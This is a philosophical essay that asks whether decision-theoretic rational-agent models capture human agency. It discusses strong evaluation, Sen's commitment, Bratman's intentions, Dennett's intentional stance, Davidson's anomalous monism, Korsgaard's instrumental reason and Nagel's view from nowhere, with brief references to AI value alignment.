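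Adding a number for degradation, the obvious way to model the man, doesn't distinguish him from someone who merely dislikes feeling ashamed. Suppose that for both, a slice of cake brings 3 units of pleasure, −2 of health and −4 of degradation. The total is −3, so each refuses the cake, but if someone talked them out of their sense of degradation, the total would be 1 and they would eat it. The person who merely dislikes feeling ashamed would be grateful to a therapist who removed the feeling, whereas a strong evaluator might think that losing it would degrade him further.

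Researchers who want AI systems to act on human values face the same problem. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preference is a *thin* concept because it only ranks one thing above another, whereas *thick* concepts such as beauty, humour and health also describe the thing they evaluate. People construct their preferences from values like these, so someone who knows only a person's preferences can't tell what that person will prefer in new cases.

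Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think it is enough to treat each value as a measurable feature with a weight. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. They propose a model with three stages. First, each value has its own procedure for assessing the options. Second, these assessments are combined as far as the situation allows, with options left unranked if the values are incomparable. Third, a decision procedure selects an action. They suggest that large language models, which seem to have learned roughly how people use evaluative words, could supply part of the model's content.

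A procedure that could tell a courageous act from a reckless one would contain some of what "courage" means, which a score of −4 for cowardice does not. This would be an improvement, though so far it is mostly a proposal. It would still leave out what Taylor considers the deepest kind of reflection, in which a person questions the terms of his own evaluations. If the overeater wonders whether "degradation" is the right word, he has no fixed standard for deciding. Taylor compares him to a philosopher whose question changes as she works on it. A fixed set of evaluation procedures doesn't carry out this kind of reflection, though nobody has shown that a program couldn't.

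Taylor is less convincing when he says that a complete utilitarian would be "an impossibly shallow character". He admits that he hasn't ruled out that the language of higher and lower is an illusion. But the reduction objection doesn't depend on ruling that out. Even if the overeater is wrong to see his habit as degrading, he still judges it that way, and a complete account of his agency would have to include that judgement.

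### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen made a similar complaint from within economics. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*, and you will feel better if the torture stops. Your concern is *commitment* if hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as the three kinds of motivation in Sen's argument.

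Sympathy is easy to model. When Ana cared about Ben's money in the prisoner's dilemma, we added his payoff to hers. Commitment is harder to model because Sen defines it as choosing an act that you expect to leave you worse off than another available act. If utility stands for welfare, someone who does this isn't maximising utility.

Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells the other to choose, and the other immediately takes the large apple. The first boy protests that this is unfair. The other asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The other then asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. Sen points out that if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he lost nothing by the other's choice, so his anger suggests that he had another motive.

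The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows commitment. The boy may have wanted the large apple all along and expected the other to have better manners. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that motivates the choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it. This is a better definition than Sen's. Ana might keep a promise because she made it, even though she knows she would feel terrible if she broke it. Keeping it could then be best for her welfare, even though that isn't why she does it.

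Sen complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes him as saying that somebody with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. But according to the blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen objected that this doesn't tell us what to choose when the two conflict. He proposed that we express our moral judgements by ranking the rankings themselves.

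If Ana considers only her own interests, she ranks the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in this order, from best to worst: only she defects, both cooperate, both defect, only she cooperates. A more reciprocal person would swap the first two, and would therefore cooperate if she expected Ben to. A still more generous person would cooperate whatever he did. Ana might have the self-interested ranking but think the reciprocal one morally better and the generous one best. If she and Ben both acted on the reciprocal ranking and trusted each other, each would get 3 instead of 1, even by their self-interested utilities.

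There are 24 ways of ranking four outcomes without ties, so a ranking of these 24 rankings can express quite subtle moral views. With it we can say that Ana acts selfishly and disapproves of herself for it, which we can't say with a single ranking of outcomes. But we can't predict from it what she will do. If she always acts on the ranking she thinks best, that ranking alone predicts her choices. If she sometimes acts on a worse one, the model needs a further rule to predict when. So Sen's objection to Harsanyi also applies to Sen's own proposal if we treat it as a theory of choice. The proposal works better as a description of moral judgement.

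The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Sen in 2005 that economists should keep a single ranking, meaning a person's judgement after considering everything, and treat sympathy and commitment as influences on it. This is simpler and may be all that economists need. But a critic can accept it too, because the ranking is then a result of Ana's judgement, and the model doesn't include the judgement itself.

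### When a new variable explains something

In these disputes, a critic names a feature of agency that the model leaves out, and a modeller adds a variable to represent it, such as a temptation score, a penalty for degradation or a ranking of rankings. The modeller can always make the new variable fit, because some function fits whatever a person does.

Adding a variable to the model only redescribes the person's choices unless somebody could measure it in one situation and use it to predict choices in another, as we did with Ana's utility for dinner. Even then, the variable may only reflect the feature's effects. It captures the feature itself only if it has the same role in the model's account of how the person decides as the feature has in the person's actual decisions.

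Dietrich and List went some way towards this in 2013 with a theory of *reason-based preferences*. They describe each option by its properties. At any time, the properties that motivate the person form a set M. A fixed weighing relation ranks combinations of properties, and the person prefers x to y when x's properties in M outweigh y's.

They proved that a person's preferences can be represented in this way if two conditions hold and her possible sets of motivating properties are varied enough. First, she must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if a new property begins to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it must stay the same. The weighing relation never changes, so the theorist has to explain any change in her preferences by a change in what motivates her.

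Suppose Ana and Carla have each promised to return some library books for Ben. Ana is motivated by keeping her promise, Carla by pleasing Ben, and both by having a free afternoon. Both return the books. If Ben has forgotten about the books and would not be pleased, the model predicts that Ana will still return them and Carla won't. If Ben remembers but releases them from the promise, it predicts that Carla will return them and Ana won't. Before making either prediction, a theorist could find out what motivates each of them by asking, or by watching how they treat other promises.

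On Peacock's definition, this is very close to the difference between commitment and sympathy. So the variable M represents the reasons on which each woman acts, as well as fitting her past choices. But the theory doesn't explain why a property belongs to M. A property can motivate someone because she thinks it is a good reason or because she craves it, and Frankfurt's wanton could have a set M too. The model also assumes that somebody knows what counts as keeping a promise.

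### Intentions and plans

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) contains the objection that modellers have answered best. Suppose someone driving from Stanford to San Francisco can take Route 101 or Route 280, and both seem equally good to her. Her preferences stay tied even after she decides on Route 280. But the decision settles the question, so she stops comparing the routes, works out how to get onto Route 280, and gives up the idea of stopping at a shop on Route 101.

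Bratman thinks intentions like this are a distinct state of mind, not a combination of beliefs and desires. They are usually parts of larger plans that a person fills in as she goes. Once she intends to do something, she tends not to reconsider it, thinks about how to do it, and rules out options that don't fit with it. Unlike a desire, an intention also has to be consistent with her beliefs and other intentions.

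Bratman describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to hit a target with a missile. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and he knows this. Trying for both is sensible, since that gives him the best chance of hitting one. But if he intended to hit both, he would be planning something he knows to be impossible. So he can want to hit a target, and try to, without intending to hit it in Bratman's sense.

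A defender of the classical model could say that stable plans merely save effort. Suppose thinking about the route again would take the driver two minutes, with a 20% chance of finding a way to save three. The expected saving is only 0.6 minutes, so she maximises utility by not reconsidering. This explains well why we have intentions, and Bratman also emphasises that people have limited time to deliberate. But it doesn't follow that forming an intention is just another option with a payoff. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you ill for a day. You will get the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it without drinking. Forming the intention would be very profitable, but you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard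 to see how you could sincerely intend to.

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formally defined intention in a logic of belief and choice, using the notion of a *persistent goal*. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes that p is not yet true, has chosen that p should become true, and will keep this goal at least until it believes that p is true or never will be. An intention is a persistent goal to have done something knowingly. Since people also drop plans that no longer serve a purpose, they added a version in which the agent may give up the goal if its reason for having the goal disappears.

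In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and desire. In their logic, someone can intend to have a tooth filled, believe that this will hurt, and not intend the pain. Georgeff and David Kinny then tested how firmly a simulated agent should keep to its plans. "Bold" agents never reconsidered a plan before finishing it, and "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. Cautious agents did better when their surroundings changed fast, but bold agents did better when they changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering.

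The agent's stored plan affects what it thinks about next, as the driver's intention does, and removing the plan would change how the agent performs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise think plans may be a better way to formalise intentions than the reward functions AI researchers often use. These functions score each moment and add up the scores, so they can't easily express a desire to keep a promise unless the description of the present moment includes the promise.

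This success doesn't support the constitutive claim. If a modeller has to add intentions to a rational-agent model to represent how people settle questions, the original model left out part of human agency, as Bratman said.

Bratman later used plans to answer Watson's question about which desires are a person's own. He suggested that people have long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons. The unwilling addict might have a policy of giving no weight to his craving. This policy could represent his own view because it gives his life coherence over time, whether or not it is of a higher order than the craving. If Bratman is right, identification could be modelled too, but the model would need to distinguish a policy the addict accepts from a habit that merely restrains him, as the puritan inhibitions did.

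### The agent's own part

David Velleman thinks the usual explanation of action can be correct at every step and still leave out the person who acts. In this explanation, which philosophers call the *standard story*, a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it cause an intention, and the intention causes the person's body to move. In his 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, Velleman says the problem is to find "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in *Agency and Alienation*).

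His example is a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. As they talk, the man takes offence at casual remarks and raises his voice, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had made him resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had led him to say hurtful things. The standard story fits, because he wanted to end the friendship, believed that insults would do it, and acted accordingly. But it seems to him that his resentment was speaking rather than him.

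One response is that the agent is an additional cause, which starts a chain of events without any earlier event causing it to. Roderick Chisholm held a view of this kind, and Frankfurt complained that it gave no reason to deny the same power to a rabbit. Velleman instead looks for something in the person's psychology that does what we take the agent to do, which is to consider the competing motives and support one of them. He thinks a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role.

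It is easy to put this desire into a formula. Let m(a) be how strongly the man's other motives push him towards an act, r(a) how well his reasons support it, and w the strength of his desire to follow reasons. He does whatever has the highest value of

m(a) + w·r(a).

Suppose ending the friendship has m = 6 and r = 1, and making peace has m = 4 and r = 3. If w is 0, he ends the friendship. If w is 2, the totals are 8 and 10, and he makes peace.

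Watson's objection to Frankfurt seems to apply again, since w only measures another desire. Velleman answers that a person can step back from any other desire and ask whether to act on it, but not from the desire for reasons, because he would already be using that desire in asking whether he has good reason to act on it. This answer is plausible, but it makes the desire special because of its part in the man's questioning of himself, which the formula doesn't represent. The formula would look the same if w measured his desire for a quiet life and r measured how quiet each act would make it, so it predicts which motive prevails without showing that the man took part.

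In *Agency and Alienation*, the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby rejects the standard story altogether. She thinks it is a mistake to look for the agent among events in the mind, and that we should start from a person acting in the world. On her view, adding another variable to the model would not capture the agent. An economist who says only that people choose *as if* they had certain beliefs and desires can ignore both Velleman and Hornsby, because he isn't describing what causes their actions. Someone who thinks the model describes the real causes has to answer their objections.

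### More than one kind of agent

A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that all these features belong to especially sophisticated agents, and that something can be an agent without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on action, distinguishes purposeful activity such as a spider's from intentional action, and both of these from the autonomous acts of self-conscious human beings. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from the University of Michigan that they updated in 2026, don't think that different forms of agency can be put on a single scale. They describe each agent by a profile of seven capacities:

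- representing its surroundings, its own state and its possible behaviour
- having goals
- assigning expected values to what it could do
- deciding
- planning and monitoring itself
- learning from results
- doing all this more or less independently

A sponge larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton are willing to call it an agent with a low profile. They don't say the same of a grain of sand, even if the current carries it along the same path.

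A rational-agent model covers the first four capacities fairly well, and later models cover some planning and learning. Chai and Railton count self-reflection, evaluation and regulating oneself by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. The defender could therefore say that fitting the model is what makes something an agent of the simplest kind. This claim is more plausible, but it no longer covers everything in human agency. It would give the wanton and the unwilling addict the same minimal status as agents, and leave the difference between them for another theory to explain.

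## Interpretation, norms and the standpoint of the person deciding

The best case for the constitutive claim comes from philosophers who start with how people understand one another. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by assuming that it is rational. If he is right, being an agent consists in fitting a certain kind of description, much as the constitutive claim says.

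### The intentional stance

Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict its movements from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she expects a pot to burn. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it will work as its makers intended, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

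Dennett applies the intentional stance to people, clams, chess computers and even thermostats. He also hoped for an exact theory of the rationality that the stance assumes. According to Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett expected this theory to be closely related to decision theory and game theory.

Dennett's intentional stance seems to work on anything, even a lectern, which behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it from the stance. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people and animals, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

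This answer raises another objection, which *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* sets out. If what makes us believers, unlike the lectern, is that our behaviour *requires* the stance, then whether something has beliefs depends on who is trying to predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every particle on Wall Street, and so the closing prices, without ever thinking of anyone as a buyer or seller. To them, we would be like thermostats. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view?

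Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict the movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would also have placed the order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would not have understood what happened.

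He then imagines a contest between a human observer and the Martian. Mrs Gardner answers a telephone call from her husband. She says that he's coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. From this alone, the human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success would look like magic to him.

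We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone needing it. Dennett adds that the Martians couldn't do without the stance entirely. If they make predictions, compare them and try to win, they have to regard themselves as having beliefs and aims.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett once sounded less sure that beliefs are real. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we can't do without talking about them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he defends a middle position using a definition of a real pattern.

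Suppose you want to send a friend a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. But if the dots form alternating bars, ten black and then ten white, you can describe the bars in a few words and then list the dots that don't fit. If a randomly scattered share e of the dots has the wrong colour, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs on average about

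900 × [−e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)]

bits. That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong it is the full 900, and the bars have vanished into the noise. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

He also describes a world in which everybody can be as good a physicist as the Martians. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off. A square with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square will be off. This rule is the world's entire physics, yet one can arrange perhaps ten trillion squares into a computer that plays chess. Someone who knew the rule but didn't know the computer was playing chess would have to update trillions of squares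 thousands of times to find its next move, while someone who did know could look for a good move and usually be right.

The definition also deals with the empty utility function that gave 1 to the way Ana actually spent her twenty evenings and 0 to every other way. Writing that function down requires listing the twenty evenings, so it takes about 32 bits, no fewer than the list alone, and therefore describes no pattern. Her utility of 0.7 for dinner does describe a pattern, because that one number covers her choices in any number of gambles. So Dennett can say that Ana is an agent and a falling stone isn't, even though some utility function fits them both.

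This is the strongest defence the constitutive claim has, but it doesn't quite support the claim in its original form. The stance draws on far more than the four axioms. Predicting Mr Gardner requires knowing what people generally want, such as food, comfort and the good opinion of their boss, none of which is in the axioms. People also don't have to satisfy the axioms for the stance to work. Most people who make the Allais choices violate independence, and we still understand them easily. Dennett allows for this by starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards. Stich thinks Dennett should drop the ideal instead, and calls it an "unfortunate infatuation".

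The stance also doesn't describe how an agent works inside. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots that would act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally gets the same results by a different method. Dennett ascribes the same beliefs and desires to all three. He could still distinguish Frankfurt's unwilling addict from the wanton, because only one of them would complain about his craving or ask for a cure. But he can't allow that two people might do and say the same things in every possible situation and still want different things. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a contribution to a debate about AI, accepts the stance as an account of our concept of agency but holds that arguments about the risks of AI need something more, such as details of how a system works.

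Dennett even accepts that two conflicting interpretations of a person could both describe real patterns. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both are usually right, and each treats his own failures as noise. They agree about most things but not about whether she will decide to kill herself. Dennett thinks that no further fact would show which of them had her true beliefs and desires, even after she had acted. Brown and Jones may find this acceptable because they only want to predict her, but it is much harder for Ella to accept because she has to decide what to do.

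### Davidson's combination

The American philosopher Donald Davidson shared much of this picture and came to it from decision theory, having run experiments on choice at Stanford in the 1950s. An experimenter who offers Ana a bet has to describe it in words, and assumes that she understands them as he does. If he is wrong about what she means by "dinner", he will also be wrong about her utilities. Davidson therefore wanted a theory for working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings at the same time.

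The theory in Davidson (2004), in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, relies on which of two sentences a person would rather have true. It uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which ranks propositions. Let d(s) measure how welcome it would be to Ana if s were true, with zero for something that is true whatever happens. It must either rain or not rain, so the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, has to be zero. Therefore

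P(rain) = d(dry) / (d(dry) − d(rain)).

If rain is worth −7 to an agent and dry weather 3, she must think there is a 30% chance of rain. We can thus infer her beliefs from her preferences, and use both to help work out what her sentences mean. In *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, Rabinowicz describes how a meeting with the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger led Davidson to modify his theory of interpretation. Rabinowicz thinks the theory still faces serious difficulties.

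Although Davidson gave decision theory this central place, he thought it too much to ask that anyone reduce belief, desire and meaning to facts about behaviour or the brain. He had given his main argument in 1970. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, begins with three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning one without exceptions.
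3. No strict law enables us to predict or explain mental events.

Davidson's principles appear to conflict. If Ana's decision to leave for dinner causes her hand to turn the door handle, the second principle requires a strict law and the third seems to exclude one. Davidson answers that events cause one another however we describe them, but a law applies to them only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* illustrates this with a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day made the bridge collapse, but we wouldn't expect a law about newsworthy events.

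A strict law covers Ana's decision and the movement of her hand, and it must be a law of physics because it can't be a law about decisions. A law of physics can cover her decision only if the decision has a physical description, and any event with a physical description is a physical event. Davidson concludes that each mental event with a physical cause or effect is identical with some physical event, although no law connects deciding in general with any physical kind. He calls this view *anomalous monism*. He also accepts supervenience, the claim that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically.

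Davidson's argument depends most on his third principle, which he defends by pointing to the role of rationality. Suppose we try to define believing that there is life on Mars as answering "yes" to a certain question. This works only if the person understands English, heard the question and means to answer truthfully, and each of these conditions is mental. However many conditions we add, we need another mental one. We can attribute a belief to someone only as part of a whole set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of her. In looking for such a set, Davidson says, we try to find her "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. We can also find her mistaken or confused, but only against a background of things she gets right.

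He compares this with measuring length. If a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we might doubt our measurements or suspect that the rods had stretched, but we couldn't assign a length to each rod, because no three numbers would fit. Transitivity is part of what we mean by length. Similarly, an interpreter who thinks Ana's preferences run in a circle will first suspect that he has misdescribed her options, as we did with Maurice and his fear of mountains.

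Length also has a constitutive rule, yet it appears in strict physical laws, so the argument needs a further reason why rationality would keep beliefs out of such laws. Davidson answers that attributions of belief depend on a different kind of evidence. An interpreter has to keep asking what it would be reasonable for Ana to think, and a physicist never asks this about a rod.

Jaegwon Kim tried to tighten Davidson's argument that no strict laws connect beliefs with brain states. If Ana believes that the concert is on Friday, and that she will miss dinner if it is, she should conclude that she will miss dinner. If strict laws connected each belief with a brain state, we could derive this connection between her beliefs from a law about brain states. But the laws of nature could have been different, so it would be an accident that people who believe the first two things tend to believe the third,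 and not part of what belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kim's argument assumes a strict psychological law, which Davidson says can't exist.

A naturalist, who thinks that science can in principle account for everything about people, can reply that geology and biology also have rough laws with exceptions, yet few people conclude that mountains are irreducible. Davidson himself supposes that most practical science consists of such laws. *A Dilemma for Davidson’s Anomalous Monism* argues that even a fully reductive physicalism, which identifies kinds of mental events with kinds of physical events, can allow for the anomaly he describes. These replies make the irreducibility Davidson claims for the mental look less special than he thought, although they don't refute his account of how we interpret each other.

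That account gives the constitutive claim some support, because it implies that nobody could have beliefs and desires without being largely rational. But an interpreter who tries to see someone as reasonable has to use his own judgement of what is true and good, which no representation theorem can supply.

### A rule that someone could break

Dennett and Davidson mostly discuss how one person understands another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson treats beliefs and desires almost entirely from the outside, as what we attribute to people to explain their behaviour. A person who is deciding something needs to know what to do, not yet how to explain her behaviour.

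The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that this difference affects even instrumental rationality, the principle that we should take the means to our ends. Most defenders of decision theory take this principle for granted, as Gauthier did when he tried to derive morality from it. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard asks why anyone should follow it.

Suppose Ana badly wants to go to a concert and knows that she has to book by noon. She has the money and the time, but she puts it off and misses the concert. She seems to have failed to take the means to her end. But an economist who infers preferences from behaviour will say that she preferred to put it off. On this description she did what she most wanted, as everyone does, whatever they do. Korsgaard attributes a view like this to the empiricist tradition that follows David Hume. She objects that a rule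 to take the means to one's ends can't guide anyone if nobody can break it.

A rationalist might say instead that "you ought to take the means to your ends" is true, as a theorem is, and that Ana overlooked it. Korsgaard thinks this also fails, but for a different reason. Ana could know this truth and still not book unless she also applied it to herself, and a second truth, that she ought to apply the first, would not help. Korsgaard's own solution, which comes from Kant, is that willing an end, rather than just wishing for it, commits you to taking the means. Ana gives herself this rule when she makes the concert her end, and it binds her because she can both accept it and fail to follow it.

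Korsgaard then argues that the instrumental principle can't be the only norm of practical reason. If nothing gives Ana a reason to adopt one end rather than another, she can avoid violating the principle by dropping an end whenever the means become unpleasant. So there must also be norms about which ends to have. Anyone who accepts this argument must reject the view, held by many decision theorists, that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical reason.

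Some philosophers doubt that the instrumental principle is a norm at all. Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, says that people must be able to violate a genuine instrumental norm, and that we must also be able to reasonably expect them to follow it. He argues that no version meets both conditions. If "Ana's end" means whatever she is now fully set on getting, we can expect her to take the means, but it is hard to see how she could fail to. If it means anything she would like, she can easily fail to take the means, but there may be nothing wrong with that. *Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives* (2006) defends the rationalists and denies that "why should I care about performing the means to my ends?" is a serious worry.

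Like Korsgaard, R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, thinks that people have a capacity for choice which desires and beliefs don't explain. But people can also be clever in pursuing ends they disapprove of. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may plan brilliantly to get his drug, or he may forget his money, which is a mistake even though he doesn't endorse the end. If the instrumental principle applied only to ends we endorse, it would not explain this mistake. Wallace suggests that the principle comes from consistency among beliefs. Someone who intends to get the drug believes that he can get it, and he can't consistently believe this if he also thinks that he needs money and won't bring any.

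The naturalist can accept much of Korsgaard's argument. No description of behaviour establishes what anyone ought to do, just as a complete history of chess tournaments doesn't make it illegal to move a rook diagonally. But a naturalist can describe people who *treat* a rule as binding, who notice when they break it, criticise others who do and try to do better. The naturalist can also explain why they do this, since creatures that never did what was needed to get food and shelter would not have survived.

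Korsgaard and the naturalist disagree about whether the rule has any authority beyond our treating it as binding, and whether he has left anything out depends on the answer. Her argument is a stronger objection to the constitutive claim, because if agents follow the rules by definition, it is pointless to tell them to do so, as Meacham and Weisberg also pointed out. A description of an agent must at least include the possibility that she falls short of a standard she accepts.

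### Predicting your own choice

A friend who knows Ana well might say there is an 80% chance that she will go to dinner tonight. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn both argued that Ana can't say the same while she is still deciding. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Spohn proposed in 1977 that a theory of decision should never assign probabilities to the acts a person is choosing between. Savage's theory meets this condition because it assigns probabilities only to states of the world. Jeffrey's does not, because it assigns them to all propositions, including "I go to dinner".

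Their main argument concerns betting. Many decision theorists measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the price she would pay for a betting ticket that pays her €1 if it happens. Suppose going to a concert is worth €10 more to Ana than going to dinner, and somebody offers to sell her, for €x, a betting ticket that pays €1 if she goes to the concert. These are her results in euros, compared with going to dinner without a betting ticket.

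| | Goes to the concert | Goes to dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | 11 − x | −x |
| Doesn't buy it | 10 | 0 |

For any price below €1, she does best by buying the ticket and going to the concert. She would pay nothing for a ticket that paid €1 if she chose dinner instead, because the €1 wouldn't make up for missing the concert. If these prices measured probabilities, she would be certain of going to the concert before she had decided to.

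Now suppose she likes the two equally. She would pay almost €1 for a ticket on either, if offered only that one, because she could make sure it won. The probabilities inferred from those prices would add up to nearly 2. So her bets show what she prefers, or what she could bring about, rather than how likely she thinks each choice is. Levi adds that if she were certain of not going to dinner, dinner would no longer be one of her options, and she would have nothing to decide.

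Several philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce, have answered that the problem is with the bets. Offering Ana the ticket changes her options, so the price she would pay is poor evidence of how confident she was before the offer. A marathon runner may think she has a 30% chance of finishing in under four hours, even though a large enough bet would make her run faster. Likewise, Ana may remember that she chose dinner on eight of the last ten such evenings, and be fairly confident that she will choose it again.

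That reply is convincing about the bets. Ana can have an opinion about what she will choose, but she can't sensibly use it as a reason for choosing. Ana usually goes to dinner, so her friend can infer that she will probably go. But if Ana said she was going because there was an 80% chance she would, she wouldn't be giving a reason for going, unless she thought her past choices showed what she enjoys.

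Naturalists can explain this difference without supposing that Ana's choice escapes the causes her friend relies on. Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a person might be wrong to believe even a perfect forecast of their own choice, because believing it would change the brain it described. The same limit applies to simple machines. An engineer can build a lamp that goes on if someone enters the prediction "off" and stays off if they enter "on". No prediction entered into the lamp will come true, but the engineer can still predict what it will do if she writes her forecast on paper instead. Ana's deliberation is similarly one of the causes of what she does, so she can't just wait to see what she will choose.

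### The view from nowhere

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that agency seems to vanish when we look at ourselves objectively. To Ana, she seems to be the source of her choice, and several possibilities seem open until she makes it. But in the objective view she is a small part of the world, and her choice is one more event with causes and effects. Nagel doesn't think it helps if the laws of nature leave some things to chance, because an uncaused event is no more Ana's doing than a caused one.

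Nagel argues that we can't preserve Ana's role in the choice by citing her reasons, because good reasons on both sides don't explain why she chose one side. We can mention the security and the pay if she becomes a lawyer, or her love of music if she becomes a clarinettist, but she had all those reasons in either case. They make her choice intelligible, but don't explain why she became a lawyer *rather than* a clarinettist. An outside observer might find the answer in some earlier state of her brain, but that explanation seems to leave Ana with nothing to do. Nagel offers no solution and doubts that anyone has found one.

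Dennett would answer that Nagel looks for agency in the wrong description. A description that includes only particles will include no agents, just as it includes no share orders, and insisting on it would be greedy reductionism. The patterns we find from the intentional stance are equally objective, and Ana's decision makes a difference in them. If she had thought longer about the clarinet, she might have chosen it. On this view, being the source of a choice just means that the choice depended on her thinking in this way.

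Nagel could accept all of this and still say that it misses his point. The pattern includes a person who deliberates, but it leaves out Ana's sense, as she decides, that the outcome is up to her in some way that no earlier facts have settled. A naturalist may reply that this sense is partly an illusion. Spinoza wrote in the seventeenth century that people think they are free because they are aware of their actions but not of the causes. Nagel hasn't ruled out such an illusion, but he has shown that Ana couldn't act on discovering it. Even if she became convinced that earlier events had settled everything, she would still have to choose between the law firm and the orchestra.

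Nagel's argument is therefore weak evidence that the world contains something beyond the reach of science, but better evidence that an outside description of a person can't replace her own view when she has to decide. This applies to rational-agent models too. Ana may read that, given her preferences, one option scores 0.56 and another 0.5, but she still has to ask whether she wants to act on those preferences.

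### What the calculator gets right

Franklin describes a calculator that shows 4 both because of its wiring and because 2 + 2 = 4. The example shows how a causal account and a standard of correctness can fit together. He thinks that saying our beliefs can't be objective because they have causes is like arguing that "we have eyes, therefore we cannot see".

Franklin grants that numbers don't push electrons around. The circuits explain why these segments of the display lit up, and arithmetic adds nothing to that explanation. But as with Putnam's square peg, the details of one machine don't explain why calculators with quite different circuits all show 4. They all show 4 because their makers wanted them to add correctly, and 4 is the correct sum.

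Suppose a damaged circuit makes one calculator show 5. A physicist can explain this display as well as the correct one, and from the physics alone, neither is a mistake. To call the 5 a mistake, we have to know that the machine is for adding and what the sum should be.

The naturalist can plausibly explain where the standard comes from. Engineers intended the calculator to add. Nobody designed the brain, but natural selection favoured brains that keep track of how many lions went into the cave and how many came out. Dennett suggests that a rule of thought may be a wise one that any self-designing system would tend to discover. The system need not contain a statement of the rule, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. This explains why creatures like us follow arithmetic fairly well, and the explanation assumes that arithmetic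 is true, as Franklin said it must.

Decision theory can have the same two roles. Ana preferred an 80% chance of dinner to a 50% chance of the concert. Dinner was worth a 70% chance of the concert to her, so the first option was better by her own standards. An account of her neurons might explain every step that led to her preference, but it would not include this reason. Here the rational-agent model adds something to the neuroscience, which critics would overlook if they complained only about what the model leaves out.

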